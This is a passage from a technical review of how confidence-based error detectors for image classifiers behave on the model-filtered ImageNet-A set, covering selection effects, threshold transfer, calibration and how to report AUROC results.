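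Results with CLIP are consistent with this. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that compares new images with a reference built from ImageNet's training images. On ImageNet-A, plain MSP ranked CLIP's answers better than both that detector and TrustVLM, which compares an image with reference photographs of the predicted class. The paper attributes this to the large shift between ImageNet's training images and ImageNet-A. Dong and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind when TrustVLM lost its lead over MSP on ImageNet-A after they replaced its reference photographs with ordinary ones.

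Han and Zhang's mentors may have a similar weakness. The mentors predicted the errors of unfamiliar classifiers nearly as well as those of the classifier they were trained on, which suggests that they had mostly learned which pictures are hard to classify.

One way to check is to keep the picture fixed and change the answer. The tester takes photographs that the classifier gets right, scores its answer, and scores the same photographs again as if the classifier had given its second choice. An error detector's score should usually drop. The scores of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors can't change, because they don't use the answer.

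It also helps to compare the detector's scores on all the ordinary photographs with its scores on all of ImageNet-A, whether or not the classifier was right. If the detector separates the two sets well but performs near chance at finding errors within ImageNet-A, it is responding to unusual pictures rather than to errors.

### Likeness to the filter model, or lower accuracy?

Of the five causes, selection on errors best explains why the collapse is so much worse for ResNet-50. MSP's AUROC falls about as much with ResNet-50 as with Shin and Kim's other four main backbones when the test set changes from ordinary ImageNet to ObjectNet, which nobody filtered with a model. When the test set changes to ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that other ResNet-50s misclassified, AUROC falls by 0.322 with ResNet-50 and by 0.173 to 0.224 with the others.

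Accuracy figures also show the influence of the filter model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers on many test sets. On most unfiltered sets, accuracy rose steadily with accuracy on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-A, the trend bent sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the filter model. Classifiers below that point scored close to chance, while above it each extra percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. If the photographs were simply hard, there would be no particular reason for the bend to fall there.

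However, the bend also suggests that similarity to ResNet-50 doesn't fully explain the failures, because weaker classifiers failed on these images even when their design was quite different. Peychev and colleagues describe earlier research that may explain this. One study found that the errors of a more accurate model are mostly a subset of the errors of a less accurate one. Another found that independently trained models share more errors than their accuracy alone would predict. If so, a weaker network would usually misclassify the images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, and a more accurate classifier could avoid the filter's effect without being very different from ResNet-50.

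Two variations on the two-class example show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In one, the second classifier is less similar to the filter model, and its margins differ from the filter model's by −4, 0 or +4. In the other, the second classifier is as similar to the filter model as before but more accurate, because all its margins are 2 points higher.

| Second classifier | Accuracy, all images | AUROC, all images | Accuracy, filtered | AUROC, filtered |
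|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 0.68 | 22% | 0.25 |
| Less similar | 63% | 0.62 | 33% | 0.39 |
| More accurate | 85% | 0.87 | 56% | 0.68 |

Both changes make the drop in AUROC much smaller. A mild drop for a newer backbone could therefore come from either one.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison in Shin and Kim's results is between ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16. The two have nearly the same accuracy and AUROC on ordinary images, but ViT-S/16's AUROC is about 0.1 higher on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ordinary images can't explain much of that gap. The comparison doesn't isolate architecture, though, because ViT-S/16 was trained on more data. ViT-S/16 is also more accurate on ImageNet-A. Its e-AURC there, 0.210, would be worse than chance if its accuracy were below about 8.5%, compared with roughly 4% for ResNet-50.

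The rise in AUROC with model size among the three ViT models also suggests that accuracy matters. Input resolution may matter too. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) compares convolutional networks with DeiT, a vision transformer. DeiT did better on ImageNet-A when both used 224-by-224-pixel images, but raising the convolutional networks' resolution, for example to 320, narrowed the gap considerably. The paper suggests this is because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller.

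To separate the effect of likeness from that of accuracy, a tester first needs to measure how alike two classifiers are. If each gets 20% of ordinary images wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4% of the images. If both are wrong on 12%, the extra 8 points are shared mistakes that their accuracy doesn't explain. The tester could then check whether this excess predicts the fall in AUROC among classifiers of similar accuracy. Shin and Kim's nine backbones are too few for that, but hundreds of ImageNet classifiers are publicly available.

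### Filtering the same images with another model

A more decisive experiment would filter one pool of photographs twice, once with a ResNet and once with a vision transformer that has the same training data and similar accuracy. The tester would then train a new ResNet and a new transformer by the same recipes but with different random seeds, and test both on both filtered sets. The different seeds are needed so that each new model gets some of the images right that the filter model of the same architecture got wrong.

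| Main cause of the collapse | ResNet on ResNet's errors | ResNet on transformer's errors | Transformer on ResNet's errors | Transformer on transformer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the filter model | Near chance | Milder drop | Milder drop | Near chance |
| A weakness of ResNets | Near chance | Near chance | Milder drop | Milder drop |
| The photographs themselves | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |

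The result would probably be a mixture. Both filtered sets should have the same number of images and go through the same label checks, and each classifier needs to classify a few hundred images correctly in each set.

No published study appears to have run this experiment and measured the AUROC of error detectors, but two have done parts of it.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of language questions with each of 18 models in turn. Their method trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal features and repeatedly removes the questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly. They then fine-tuned all 18 models separately and tested them on every filtered set.

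Filtering with stronger models lowered the accuracy of nearly all the models. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Almost every model also fell several places in the ranking on the set it had filtered, and none rose. The selection account requires this pattern, although Phang and colleagues measured accuracy and not the ranking of confidence scores.

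Guo ran the closest equivalent experiment on images, applying a simplified version of ImageNet-A's rule to ordinary validation photographs with eight filter models. The share of wrong labels among the remaining images grew with the strength of the model, from 14% with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to 24% with ResNet-50 and 57% with BEiTv2-L, a large transformer. Repeating the experiment with a modern filter model would therefore require correcting the labels first, because label errors alone could make a detector lose its signal. The full rule also leaves very few images (223 with ResNet-50 and 58 with BEiTv2-L), so a test of detectors would need a larger pool or a less strict filter.

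Some properties of the images hardly depended on the filter. With all eight models, the object in a typical correctly labelled survivor covered between 17% and 24% of the picture, about half the usual size. Small objects therefore seem to be hard for every model, which supports the idea that some of the difficulty comes from the photographs.

Guo also compared 103 classifiers on two benchmarks, each filtered with a different model. ResNet-50, the filter for ImageNet-A, came last on that benchmark. ImageNet-Hard contains images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 crops, and CLIP ViT-L/14 came last there, behind even AlexNet, although it gets about 71% of ImageNet-A right. The benchmarks draw on different images, so this is not a clean comparison, but a model's rank clearly depends a great deal on whether it was used as the filter.

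### Are filtered sets a fair test?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that filtering makes a test more informative because it removes pictures that a classifier can get right through a shortcut such as the background. Their photographs also fooled other networks, both weaker and stronger, and they conclude that these networks share real weaknesses. They had reason to doubt that the failures would carry over, because in language research weaker models often correctly answered questions that had fooled a stronger one.

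Later work partly supports them. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that vision transformers were susceptible to the same photographs despite their very different design. But the paper advises caution in comparing the two kinds of network on ImageNet-A, because using a ResNet-50 to select the images may have made the set harder for ResNets.

Taori and colleagues are more critical, arguing that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for the models that existed at the time. Their example from language research is Swag, a filtered set of questions about everyday situations. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Scores on ImageNet-A have risen in a similar way, and the best classifiers now reach about 90%.

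Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed unpredictably with the choice of filter model, even apart from each model's disadvantage on its own set. They suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining questions may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and small differences change the ranking. They also found that stronger filter models left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Filtering with a varied group of models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would not resolve the disputed labels. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to judge how hard a set is.

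The objection is stronger for error detectors than for accuracy. The classifier's mistakes on ImageNet-A are real, and a user would want a detector to catch them. But AUROC compares those mistakes with the right answers in the same set, and the filter distorts the two groups very differently. In the two-class example, it keeps seven of the second classifier's nine wrong answers and only two of its eighteen right ones. An AUROC near 0.5 on ImageNet-A therefore shows that ResNet-50's mistakes there are about as confident as its few remaining right answers, but not that they are as confident as its right answers on ordinary photographs.

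## Reporting the result and setting a threshold

Users act on a threshold, usually chosen on ordinary photographs with known labels. The important result on hard photographs is therefore how many mistakes score above that threshold. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it only compares answers within the same test set.

### One threshold, two sets of photographs

Suppose a user sets the threshold of an MSP detector to accept 80% of the classifier's answers on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. The classifier gets 90% of these photographs and 4% of ImageNet-A right. The table shows how the same threshold might sort the answers on 1,000 photographs from each set.

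| Photographs | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary | 770 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 3.75% |
| 1,000 from ImageNet-A | 8 of 40 | 144 of 960 | 95% |

These counts are hypothetical, but they fit AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.55 if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Shin and Kim measured similar AUROCs for ResNet-50.

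The threshold stops 85% of the mistakes on ImageNet-A and only 70% of those on ordinary photographs. It still accepts nearly five times as many wrong answers on ImageNet-A, because mistakes there are 9.6 times as common. In general,

wrong answers accepted per 1,000 images = 1,000 × error rate × share of wrong answers above the threshold

AUROC does not determine the error rate or the share of answers above the threshold. If every ImageNet-A score in the example rose by the same amount, enough for half the right answers to pass, the AUROC would still be 0.55, but the threshold would accept about 406 wrong answers. If every score fell far enough, it would accept none. Even with an AUROC of 1, a threshold of 0.80 accepts every answer if all the right answers score 0.95 and all the wrong ones score 0.90.

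FPR95 does use a threshold, but the tester needs ImageNet-A's own labels to set it. FPR95 therefore doesn't show how a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs would perform on ImageNet-A.

A stricter threshold would not make the accepted ImageNet-A answers reliable. For 95% of them to be right, it would have to reject at least 958 of the 960 wrong answers, even if it accepted all 40 right ones. Always referring the lowest-scoring fifth of each batch to a person would be worse than a fixed threshold. On 1,000 ImageNet-A photographs, that rule would accept about 766 wrong answers, because it accepts 80% of each batch however low the scores are.

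### Thresholds tested on new images

Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested a fixed threshold on two sizes of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images in text. The model chose one of four labels for each photograph of food, and its score was the average probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. Ferdous set each model's threshold to accept 90% of its answers on 100 clean photographs, then applied it to altered copies of the same photographs.

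| Model | Photographs | Answers accepted, of 100 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Clean | 90 | 2 |
| Small | Very dark | 48 | 6 |
| Small | Strong glare | 65 | 12 |
| Large | Clean | 90 | 0 |
| Large | Very dark | 39 | 0 |
| Large | Strong glare | 44 | 0 |

Ferdous attributes the difference to ranking, since the average AUROC was 0.80 for the small model and 0.98 for the large one. The large model also made fewer mistakes to begin with, giving 20 wrong answers on the very dark photographs compared with 41 for the small one. With only 100 photographs per condition, the large model's true rate of accepted mistakes could be as high as about 3%. Choosing among four foods is also much easier than choosing among ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

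*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) gives a comparable figure for ImageNet-A itself. It tests ResNets of several sizes, groups of up to 30 ResNet-50s, and ResNets with an epinet, a small added network meant to improve uncertainty estimates. Every model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 95% on fewer than 5% of the photographs. An MSP threshold of 0.95 would therefore accept fewer than 50 wrong answers per 1,000 photographs. The paper doesn't report how many right answers the same threshold would reject on ordinary photographs.

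Conformal prediction also uses a threshold set on ordinary images, but it returns a set of classes instead of a single answer. In the simplest version, the set contains every class whose probability exceeds the threshold. The tester chooses the threshold so that the set includes the true class at a target rate, such as 90%. This rate is guaranteed only if new images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

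In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) set thresholds on half of the ImageNet validation images and reused them on other datasets. The table shows how often the simplest method's prediction set included the true class.

| Classifier | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 50.4% | 2.9% |
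| ResNet-152 | 90.0% | 53.4% | 17.6% |
| DeiT-B | 89.9% | 55.4% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B | 90.0% | 58.1% | 48.6% |

The guarantee fails on both shifted sets. The four classifiers are within 8 points of each other on ImageNet-R, which was not filtered with a model, but up to 46 points apart on ImageNet-A. As with AUROC, ResNet-50 does far worse than the others only on the set selected partly using ResNet-50s.

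Another method, adaptive prediction sets, adds classes from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a threshold, so an unsure classifier returns a longer list. With ViT-B on ImageNet-A, the list included the true class 80.3% of the time but averaged 16 classes, compared with about 5 on ordinary photographs. A reviewer can tell from a 16-class list that a picture is hard to classify, but not what it shows. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) found that, with three large pretrained models, this method met or nearly met its target on shifted sets, including ImageNet-A, by returning longer lists.

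*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends setting thresholds on a large held-out set, using confidence bounds such as Clopper–Pearson intervals, and testing new images for distribution shift. In the first example, 30 of the 800 accepted answers on ordinary photographs were wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 5.3% for the true error rate. This interval accounts for sampling error on ordinary photographs but not for a change in the kind of photograph, and on ImageNet-A, 95% of accepted answers were wrong.

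A shift test compares the features of recent images with those of the images used to set the threshold. It would probably detect a batch made up entirely of ImageNet-A photographs, but it could miss a few hard images mixed in with ordinary ones.

### Calibration on ImageNet-A

A threshold on MSP can be interpreted the same way on new images if the classifier is calibrated on them. If 800 accepted answers have an average MSP of 0.96, a calibrated classifier gets about 32 of them wrong, whichever set they come from, and an overconfident classifier gets more than that wrong.

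Older classifiers were badly overconfident on ImageNet-A. In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* (2021), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and measured the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. Their charts show gaps of roughly 30 to 65 percentage points for ResNets and related convolutional networks.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" plots a ResNeXt-101's accuracy on ImageNet-A against the share of images it answers. The model gets 5.85% of all the images right, and the chart's accuracy scale stops at 25%, so most of its answers were wrong even when it answered only the images it was most confident about.

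Lu and colleagues reported that their epinet models had average confidence between 34% and 42% on ImageNet-A, and called this reasonable. It is much lower than the 99% confidence ResNet-50 had in some well-known mistakes. But the epinet models got less than 10% of the images right, so their average confidence was at least 24 points too high. On ImageNet-O, the ResNets and ResNet ensembles were even more confident than on ordinary photographs.

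Lu and colleagues recalibrated models using temperatures tuned on ordinary ImageNet images, and every model's results on ImageNet-A got worse. For the groups of ResNets, the tuned temperature was below 1, which raised confidence that was already too high on ImageNet-A.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that newer classifiers tend to be underconfident on ordinary images and become better calibrated or slightly overconfident under distribution shift, but ConvNeXt stays underconfident even under severe shifts. The tests included ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2, a later test set built to resemble ordinary ImageNet.

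This suggests that thresholds may transfer better with newer models, even though their ranking also gets worse on ImageNet-A. With ConvNeXt-B, for example, Shin and Kim found that the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.871 to 0.698. A classifier can become less confident on a hard set overall, which keeps many mistakes below the threshold, and still get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones within that set.

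Recent studies of CLIP also measure calibration on ImageNet-A. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) covers methods that adapt the model during testing, and *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers prompt learning. Both report accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This error can be low even when confidence scores are poor at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

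Ferdous also asked the small, uncompressed Qwen2-VL model to state its confidence as a number. These stated values had a lower calibration error than the probabilities of the answer text (0.011 versus 0.053), but they were much worse at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.56 versus 0.95. A published result should therefore include both ranking and calibration, or the number of wrong answers accepted at a fixed threshold.

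### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a result on ImageNet-A. The right-hand column gives this information for MSP with ResNet-50, using Shin and Kim's results, with estimates where they don't report a figure.

| Item | MSP with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | resnet50.a1_in1k, trained on ImageNet-1K |
| Relation to the filter model | Same architecture, different weights |
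| Classes allowed as answers | Not reported (200 or 1,000) |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Not reported; about 4% |
| Right and wrong answers | Not reported; about 300 and 7,200 |
| AUROC on ImageNet-A | 0.554 (chance 0.5) |
| 95% interval for AUROC | Not reported; about 0.52 to 0.59 |
| e-AURC on ImageNet-A | 0.130 (chance not reported; about 0.13) |
| AUROC on ordinary ImageNet | 0.876, all 1,000 classes |
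| AUROC on an unfiltered shifted set | 0.810 on ObjectNet |
| Images used to tune the detector | None; MSP has no settings |
| Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 at a threshold set on ordinary images | Not reported |

Accuracy is the most important missing figure, because the numbers of right and wrong answers, the interval and the chance level of e-AURC all depend on it. The 4% estimate comes from other detectors in the same study that ranked the images almost randomly. Dong and colleagues report accuracy beside AURC, AUROC and FPR95, so readers can work out the chance levels.

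Results on ordinary photographs and ObjectNet help show whether a detector that fails on ImageNet-A can detect errors on other images. A study that compares several detectors should report the last row for each, using thresholds that accept the same share of ordinary photographs.

### Wording the conclusion

An error detector's AUROC on ImageNet-A can be above chance, indistinguishable from chance, below chance or undefined. Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 results provide examples of the first three. The AUROC is undefined for any classifier that gets every photograph wrong.

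| Outcome | Misleading sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | "MSP still detects errors on ImageNet-A." | "With ResNet-50, MSP has an AUROC of 0.554 on ImageNet-A, probably above chance but far below its 0.876 on ordinary photographs." |
| Indistinguishable from chance | "ViM's scores on ImageNet-A are random." | "With ResNet-50, ViM has an AUROC of 0.505 on ImageNet-A. Random scores would usually fall between about 0.47 and 0.53, so the test found no clear signal, but a weak one is possible." |
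| Below chance | "TrustScore carries no information on ImageNet-A." | "With ResNet-50, TrustScore ranks wrong answers above right ones in 58% of pairs on ImageNet-A, although its AUROC on ObjectNet is 0.767." |
| Undefined | "MSP fails completely on ImageNet-A, with an AUROC of 0." | "The classifier got all 7,500 ImageNet-A photographs wrong, so AUROC is undefined and the test provides no evidence about how well MSP ranks its answers." |

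An AUROC based on very few correct answers needs almost as much caution as an undefined one. Kasa and Taylor's ResNet-50 classified 0.03% of ImageNet-A correctly, or about two photographs. Its AUROC would depend almost entirely on the model's confidence in those two answers, so reporting the count without the AUROC would be better.

The result depends heavily on the dataset and the backbone, but "MSP fails on natural adversarial images" names neither. All four better sentences name the dataset, and the first three also name the backbone.

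### How an average hides a collapse

ImageNet-A is only one of the 77 test conditions in Shin and Kim's main average, so leaving it out raises MSP's average AUROC with ResNet-50 only slightly, from 0.839 to 0.843. The average would be 0.832 if MSP had ranked every wrong answer on ImageNet-A above every right one, and 0.845 if it had ranked them perfectly.

A detector that ranks ImageNet-A images in reverse can also look useful on average. With ResNet-50, RMDS++ scores 0.365 on ImageNet-A but averages about 0.76 over the 77 conditions, which is "fair" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale.

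Averaging over fewer sets makes a failure on one set easier to see, but the average can still hide it. If AUROC falls by 0.3 on one set, the average falls by 0.004 over 77 sets and by 0.075 over four. Giving ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A equal weight lowers MSP's average with ResNet-50 from 0.839 to 0.740. That would still count as fair, even though MSP's ranking on ImageNet-A is close to chance.

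Undefined results are also a problem because they can't be averaged. Ferdous marks AUROC as "n/a" for conditions with too few errors and leaves those conditions out of the average. That is better than entering 0 or 0.5, but the average then covers different conditions for different models. A summary should state how many conditions were left out and why, and give the ImageNet-A result next to the average.
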